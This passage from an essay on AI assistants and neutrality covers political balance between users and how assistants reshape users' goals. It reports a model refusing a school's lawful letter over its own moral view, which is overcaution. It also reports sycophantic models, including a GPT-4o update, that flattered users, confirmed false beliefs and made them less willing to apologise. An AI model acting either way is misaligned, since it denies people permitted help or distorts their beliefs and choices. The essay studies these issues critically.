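| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
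| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among models with different leanings | Some viewpoints may lack the money to build a model |

A developer can treat Maya and Ruth equally in two natural but opposite ways: it can give them the same answer (uniform neutrality), or give each of them an assistant that is equally on her side (reflective neutrality).

Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the first four approaches models were using in early 2025. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of cases and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. When asked about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time.

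The researchers counted that caution as a fault because they had decided that universal rights need no balancing. Most liberals would agree, but this is a moral judgment, and the researchers call their choice of ideal answers subjective. GPT-4o also labelled all the responses, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. These models are all old now, so the results are more useful for illustrating the choices than for predicting current behaviour.

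### Three policies and two campaigns

Zuckerberg's policy is close to reflective neutrality, since he wants agents to share each user's goals and values. In Meta's essay, he complains that one leading model refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He doesn't name the model or give a source. If the story is true, the school had a lawful aim that many parents support, and the model refused to help because of a moral opinion the school didn't share.

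OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together", which commits ChatGPT to being objective by default, with the user in control. A user can ask for a one-sided essay and get one. The 2025 editions also allow political persuasion in general, but not manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. Users can change ChatGPT's tone, but OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says these settings "don't change the facts".

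In the current version of its constitution, from January 2026, Anthropic sets out the values it trains Claude to have. It asks Claude to help people on their own terms and from their own perspective, while caring about their long-term wellbeing and about harm to others. It compares Claude's position on divisive questions to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides and keeps personal opinions out of the work. Claude may still decline a task it considers seriously unethical.

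Suppose the council is about to vote on Sunday trading, and Maya and Ruth each make the same three requests. The table shows what an assistant following each policy would probably do.

| Request | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the council for my side | Helps both | Helps both, since each asked for one side | Helps both, with the best case for each |
| Would Sunday trading be good for the town? | May lean towards yes for Maya and no for Ruth | Gives both the same facts and main arguments | Gives both a balanced answer and no opinion of its own |
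| Write as 40 invented residents, playing on each councillor's private fears | Depends on its "legal and safety boundaries" | Refuses both | Refuses both |

The first request most resembles the school's letter, and the three policies agree about it. OpenAI counts refusing a political request without good reason as a form of bias, and Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when someone asks. Zuckerberg's story is therefore evidence that a model can fall short of its developer's policy, not that rival developers want models to refuse such letters. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Meta's own Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, although Meta now has newer models.

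Training can still give a model conflicting aims. One of the traits Anthropic has used in training Claude since early 2024 is avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. A cautious model might take that as a reason to refuse both campaign letters, which would be even-handed but help neither woman.

The policies differ on the second request. Maya might enjoy hearing that Sunday trading would be good for everyone, but she would then arrive at the council meeting unprepared for Ruth's arguments. An agent can share its user's ends without sharing her factual beliefs, and it usually serves those ends better that way. Zuckerberg writes about sharing goals and values, so Meta could adopt this distinction. A separate problem is that if the agent kept agreeing with Maya about values too, it might gradually change what she wanted.

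The third request would deceive the councillors, whichever side it came from. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved much as the table suggests in tests of influence campaigns. It helped with the legitimate messaging but wouldn't produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent voices. Refusing both women treats them equally, but the refusal would hurt Maya more if she has few allies and Ruth's church has 200 members who would gladly write real letters.

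None of the three policies is completely neutral. Zuckerberg wants agents to reflect users' values and not Meta's, yet in the same essay he wants the world's leading AI systems to "encode our values", by which he means those of the United States and other democracies. The two aims are compatible if those values are the liberal ones that let people pursue different goals. But the agent would then not be neutral toward a user who rejects those values.

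The default also doesn't bind everyone, because Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude configure it to reflect their values, within its usage rules. A church and a retailers' association could each offer its members a Claude that favored its own views. This resembles neutrality through diversity, and it works best when both sides can afford to build a product.

### Do some ends deserve more help?

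Perfectionists think that some ways of life are better than others and that institutions may promote the better ones. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass, and he was willing to say that counting grass was good for this man. A perfectionist might think that an assistant with one spare hour should use it to help someone training to be a nurse rather than the grass counter.

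If computing power is plentiful, the assistant can help with both nursing and grass-counting, and the question hardly comes up. If it is scarce, giving each person the same allowance avoids having to rank the two. A perfectionist would object that this wastes hours on grass-counting, and if perfectionism is true, it does. But anyone who ranked people's ends to prevent the waste would also make mistakes. When a friend wrongly dismisses someone's hobby, that person has other friends, whereas a developer's mistakes would affect a billion users at once.

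The perfectionist has a better case when users don't yet know what they want. If a 19-year-old asks what to do with her life, an assistant that lists nursing and grass-counting as equally promising is no use to her. An assistant could instead ask what she cares about and work from her answers, which leaves most of the judgment to her. But it still has to choose which careers to mention, and it can't do that without some idea of what is worth doing.

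Raz's own perfectionism gives a developer little reason to prefer either Maya or Ruth. He thought there are many good ways of life, some of them incompatible, and that people should choose among them for themselves. They can do that only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and some options depend on customs, such as a shared day of rest, that no individual can keep going alone. A perfectionist might therefore support public help for Ruth's kind of life, because equally capable agents tend to weaken it. This answers Nagel's objection more directly than Rawls does, though a town council seems better suited than a software company to provide that help.

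Liberals reply that an assistant can have limits without ranking ways of life. A developer can explain to both Maya and Ruth why the assistant won't write letters from invented residents, and the explanation doesn't imply that baking or resting on Sundays is the worse way to live. The same holds for refusing to help with poisonings or theft. The model's handling of the school's letter doesn't meet this standard if its only reason was that testing is wrong.

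But the model could have given a different reason, that standardised tests harm poorer children. It would then have appealed to harm, as liberals recommend, and still taken a side in an argument about education. The liberal reply works well when people with very different ends agree that something is harmful, but less well the more broadly a developer defines harm. Altman's "corrosive societal effects" are a very broad category of harm.

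Developers could let the law settle disputes about what is harmful. Standardised testing is legal, so the assistant would help with the letter, and anyone who objected could use the same assistant to campaign to change the law. This is a good rule in a democracy. But in a country that bans criticism of the ruling party, an assistant that followed every local law would help the party's supporters write letters and refuse to help its opponents. A developer that wanted to serve both would have to decide that some laws shouldn't be followed.

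## Assistants that change what their users want

Maya and Ruth knew what they wanted before they asked for help, so the difficulty was how to be neutral between them. Many people are less sure. They ask an assistant whether to leave a job or forgive a friend, and the answer partly shapes the goal they settle on. The empowerment reading takes people's goals as given. But if an assistant helps form those goals, its user could gain a great deal of power and use it to pursue goals she would never have chosen otherwise.

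### Sour grapes and unwanted desires

The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called a preference adaptive if a person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without choosing or noticing the change. He didn't object to people who deliberately train themselves to want less, or who change their minds because they have learned something. He argued that if people's wants shrink to fit their circumstances, satisfied wants are poor evidence that the circumstances are good.

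Suppose Nadia has five goals, one of which is to play the cello in an orchestra. Her assistant helps her achieve three of the others. If it then persuades her that the remaining two never suited her, she has achieved three goals out of three instead of three out of five. She is more satisfied, although nothing in her life has improved. Changing a user's wishes may often be easier than fulfilling them. But giving up the cello might also be sensible. If Nadia gave it up after seeing accurate figures on how few people pass orchestra auditions, Elster wouldn't call her new preference adaptive.

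Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) distinguishes having a desire from wanting to have it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't. The drug therefore isn't one of his ends, and an assistant that helped him get it wouldn't be empowering him.

Endorsement isn't a sufficient test, however, because an assistant that can change what people want may also change what they endorse. After a year of hearing that orchestras are for snobs, Nadia might want to quit and be glad that she wants to. To judge whether the goal is hers, we would also need to know how she came to have it.

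### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, had one AI model filter out irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest. More than 95% of the ratings they checked against human ones were within one level on a four-level scale.

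They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. One of their examples is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking the economy above the forest. Or she might be short of time and let the assistant write a public comment that doesn't reflect her view.

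A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, whether or not it occurred. They also counted conversations with clear signs that it had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the assistant may distort | A severe case | Conversations with clear signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
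| Value judgments | The user trusts only its moral guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

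The figures for particular topics matter more for the empowerment reading, because people are much more likely to form their goals while talking about a marriage than while fixing a program. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

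In most of the worrying cases, the assistant gave users what they asked for. It distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with users, and rarely by inventing facts. Some people asked "am I wrong?" and accepted the assistant's judgment that their partner was toxic or narcissistic. Others asked it to write complete romantic messages and sent them unchanged. Some of them regretted it, and the researchers report the phrase "it wasn't me".

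Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed, and people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

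Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than average, whichever kind of distortion was involved. Ratings were well below average when users had clearly acted or judged against their own values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs. It seems that people rate an assistant lower for harm they notice, and that people who have adopted a false belief don't notice it.

### What happens after the conversation

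The study covers single conversations and can't follow a user from one to the next. Suppose a woman leaves her husband after Claude calls him manipulative. The transcript won't show whether she is grateful or regrets it five years later, or what she would have done if she had talked to her sister instead.

The count of clear cases of harm is therefore probably too low, as the researchers say. They found no clear cases of distorted values in the December sample, but someone whose values an assistant had thoroughly changed would have no reason to complain. The figures for potential harm are probably too high, because they include people who asked for advice, thought it over and sensibly took it.

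Experiments allow comparisons that transcripts don't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those given a sycophantic model, meaning one that flatters and agrees too readily, were about 25% more convinced that they were right than those given a franker one, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic model behaved much like ordinary products. The researchers tested 11 of these on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

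These effects appeared after one conversation, and the experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, so some participants may have apologised the next day. But someone who wants to be a good friend and becomes less willing to apologise when in the wrong is worse off by their own standards.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Participants in that experiment rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. OpenAI had already found that such approval can mislead. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Part of the update rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs up. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released it.

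The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. The company concluded that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that it should have listened to the testers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would detect advice that people come to regret, but not what happened to Nadia, because she would still report a year later that she had achieved everything she wanted.

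Continued use, which Zuckerberg treats as a sign of alignment, is no better a measure. People may keep using an assistant because it flatters them or because they can no longer decide without it. A good driving instructor's pupils stop taking lessons once they can drive. Similarly, a nervous user might use an assistant less often after it taught her to trust her own judgment, and a company that tracked daily use would record this as a failure.

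A developer's business model can widen the gap between how much people use an assistant and how much it empowers them. An extra hour of conversation costs the developer money if users pay a flat monthly fee, but earns it money if advertisers pay. A developer that trained its assistant to lengthen conversations would reward answers that invite another question over equally useful answers that settle the matter. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes Altman's description of social media feeds, which mostly depend on advertising, as "the first at-scale misaligned AIs".

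Advertising also raises a problem that engagement targets don't, because it is often meant to create a want. A writing tool can easily do something similar, according to a study led by Cornell University researchers and reported in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. People answered questions about issues such as the death penalty while an AI suggested text that deliberately favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, even if they didn't use the suggestions. Most didn't notice the bias or the change in their views, and warning them made no difference. The two experiments involved 2,582 people, according to the abstract of the paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

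The researchers built in the bias on purpose. They asked about attitudes soon afterwards, so the effect may fade, and they tested political opinions rather than shopping. Still, an assistant sponsored by a holiday company could presumably nudge someone in a similar way when they wonder how to spend the summer.

### Testing for agency

A developer could test whether an assistant behaves in ways that support its users' agency, instead of asking whether they are pleased. Sturgeon and colleagues define agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on purpose. Their test has 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours. One AI model wrote the messages, and another graded the answers of 25 assistants.

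| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
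| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The second behaviour is closest to the problem of assistants changing what users want. The simulated users cared more about something odd, such as palindromes, than something conventional, such as money. Assistants scored well for helping these users on their own terms rather than steering them back towards the conventional goal. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this behaviour, with 25.1%, while Meta's did best, with 56.2%. On leaving major decisions to the user, Anthropic's models came first with 59.5%, and those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came last with 17.8%.

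Newer models weren't consistently better. Four of the newest tested scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, which many older ones almost never did. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%. All these models are now old. Each test was also a single message, whereas influence on someone's values probably builds up over months.

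The test also depends on a view of agency that people can reasonably reject. In its prompts about important decisions, users give a reason for wanting the model to decide, such as stress, and the model loses points if it decides for them. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people may prefer assistants with lower scores, and discourage developers from treating the scores as a target.

### Do shared assistants make people more alike?

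If a billion people use the same few assistants, a slight push in one direction could make their goals more alike without anyone noticing. Most of the evidence so far is about writing.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them an AI model to use as they liked. Those who let it write much of the text produced essays that resembled one another, and the share of their essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

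People chose how heavily to use the AI, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most. A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise them. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in much the same direction. Some of the models' revisions altered an essay's conclusion even when the researchers had asked only for better grammar.

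*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found a more limited effect in 61,565 programs entered in 285 online contests. Many of these programs need an arbitrary starting number, called a seed. By May 2026, 92% of the programs with a seed used 42, a Douglas Adams joke that AI models repeat. The programs' wording also became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but their methods of solving the problem did not. The contests reward originality, which may have helped keep the methods varied.

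Burtch thinks this happens because people choose the method themselves and leave details such as the seed to the AI, so only the choices they delegate converge. If he is right, sharing an assistant won't make people's goals alike as long as they use it only to pursue goals they already have. Their goals could converge if they asked it what to aim for, as some of Claude's users did.

The evidence about the models themselves is less settled. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the answers fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the answers with people's. If most people also say that time is a river or a thief, the models may be no more repetitive than their users.

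*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results. Those whose results included an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary did. If everyone read the same summary, their opinions would presumably converge, but the experiment did not measure whether this happened.

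Personal agents might preserve variety by adapting to each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adjust their language to an AI, and examines when a personalised AI keeps their language more diverse than a shared one does. Zuckerberg could fairly cite this paper in favour of agents that share their users' values.

### Forming ends with other people

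People often reconsider what they want because someone disagrees with them. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, who studies media innovation at the University of Oslo, argues in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that private agents may weaken the relationships in which this happens. He expects people to ask chatbots the questions they used to ask a neighbour or colleague. A chatbot is always available, and users don't have to do anything for it in return. He calls the trend "AI individualism" and thinks human relationships are valuable partly because we can't fully customise them.

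Ruth's wish for quiet Sundays is the kind that people usually form together. She might have picked it up over meals at other people's homes, and she might have dropped or softened it after an argument with Maya. If both women talk mainly to their agents, each may become more certain of her own wishes and less aware of the other's.

Brandtzaeg acknowledges that an agent can be a lifeline for isolated people. He also cites research that links heavy chatbot use with loneliness, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

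*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence, from a randomised experiment in which people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. By the end, those with a flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral AI. They spent no less time with others, though three weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse. The comparison with the neutral AI suggests that flattery, which developers can reduce, lowered people's satisfaction.

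Personalisation may matter less than people fear. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Some used an AI with access to their earlier conversations or survey answers, and others used one with no information about them. How close people felt to the AI depended mainly on how often they had used it, not on whether it was personalised, although personalisation affected how they shared information and sought advice.

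### When influence is acceptable

Friends, teachers and books also shape what people want. A chemistry teacher who inspires a pupil has changed the pupil's goals, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. An assistant that tells its users anything interesting will have some influence on their goals.

Teachers and books also change what people want, which is a good reply to anyone who wants assistants to leave people's ends untouched. But a pupil has many teachers, who encourage different goals and seldom profit from the pupil's choice of career. Holy books have reached billions of readers, but they can't adjust their arguments to each reader's weaknesses. An assistant can combine a book's reach with a friend's knowledge of the person, and its developer may profit from what users come to want.

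People may also choose to delegate. Someone who hates planning meals can let an assistant choose every dinner for a year, and a believer may reasonably follow a rabbi's guidance on moral questions. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. Under Frankfurt's distinction, a person who has thought about relying on an assistant and is content to do so differs from one who wishes they could stop.

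Trying to protect users from influence can itself be paternalistic. If a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss her brother's wedding, and the assistant only asks what she values, it is withholding an opinion she requested. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, but many religious people think their values come from God or tradition. And when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because it seemed to understand them best.

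Correcting facts is easier to defend than correcting values. Mill thought it was right to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man didn't want to fall into the river. Telling the woman that her brother may have been hurt gives her something to consider and leaves the decision to her. An assistant could also be frank by default and let people choose a gentler style once they know that flattery tends to make people less willing to apologise.

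The empowerment reading can allow assistants to influence people's ends if it sets conditions on how the influence works. The assistant should give its user reasons she can examine, and leave her able to hear other views, change her mind, and learn who gains if she agrees. The audition figures would meet these conditions, but a year of remarks about snobs or a sponsor's hidden nudges would not. Disclosure alone isn't enough, since warnings didn't protect people from the biased writing tool. Developers would also have to refuse to train assistants to make users want what suits a sponsor.

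Influence that is acceptable for each person can still be harmful in total. If an assistant gave a million school-leavers sound reasons to study nursing, each could weigh them freely, but far too many might apply. Burtch makes a similar point about code, where a suggestion that is harmless to one programmer can create a shared weakness if everyone accepts it. Several independent assistants would help, as would assistants that ask people for their own ideas before offering any.

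Developers could check for unwelcome influence by asking volunteers which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would dread. They could then randomly give some of them a different assistant, or none, and after a year compare everyone's goals with their original answers. If a volunteer had written that she dreaded giving up the cello, her being content without it would not count as a success.
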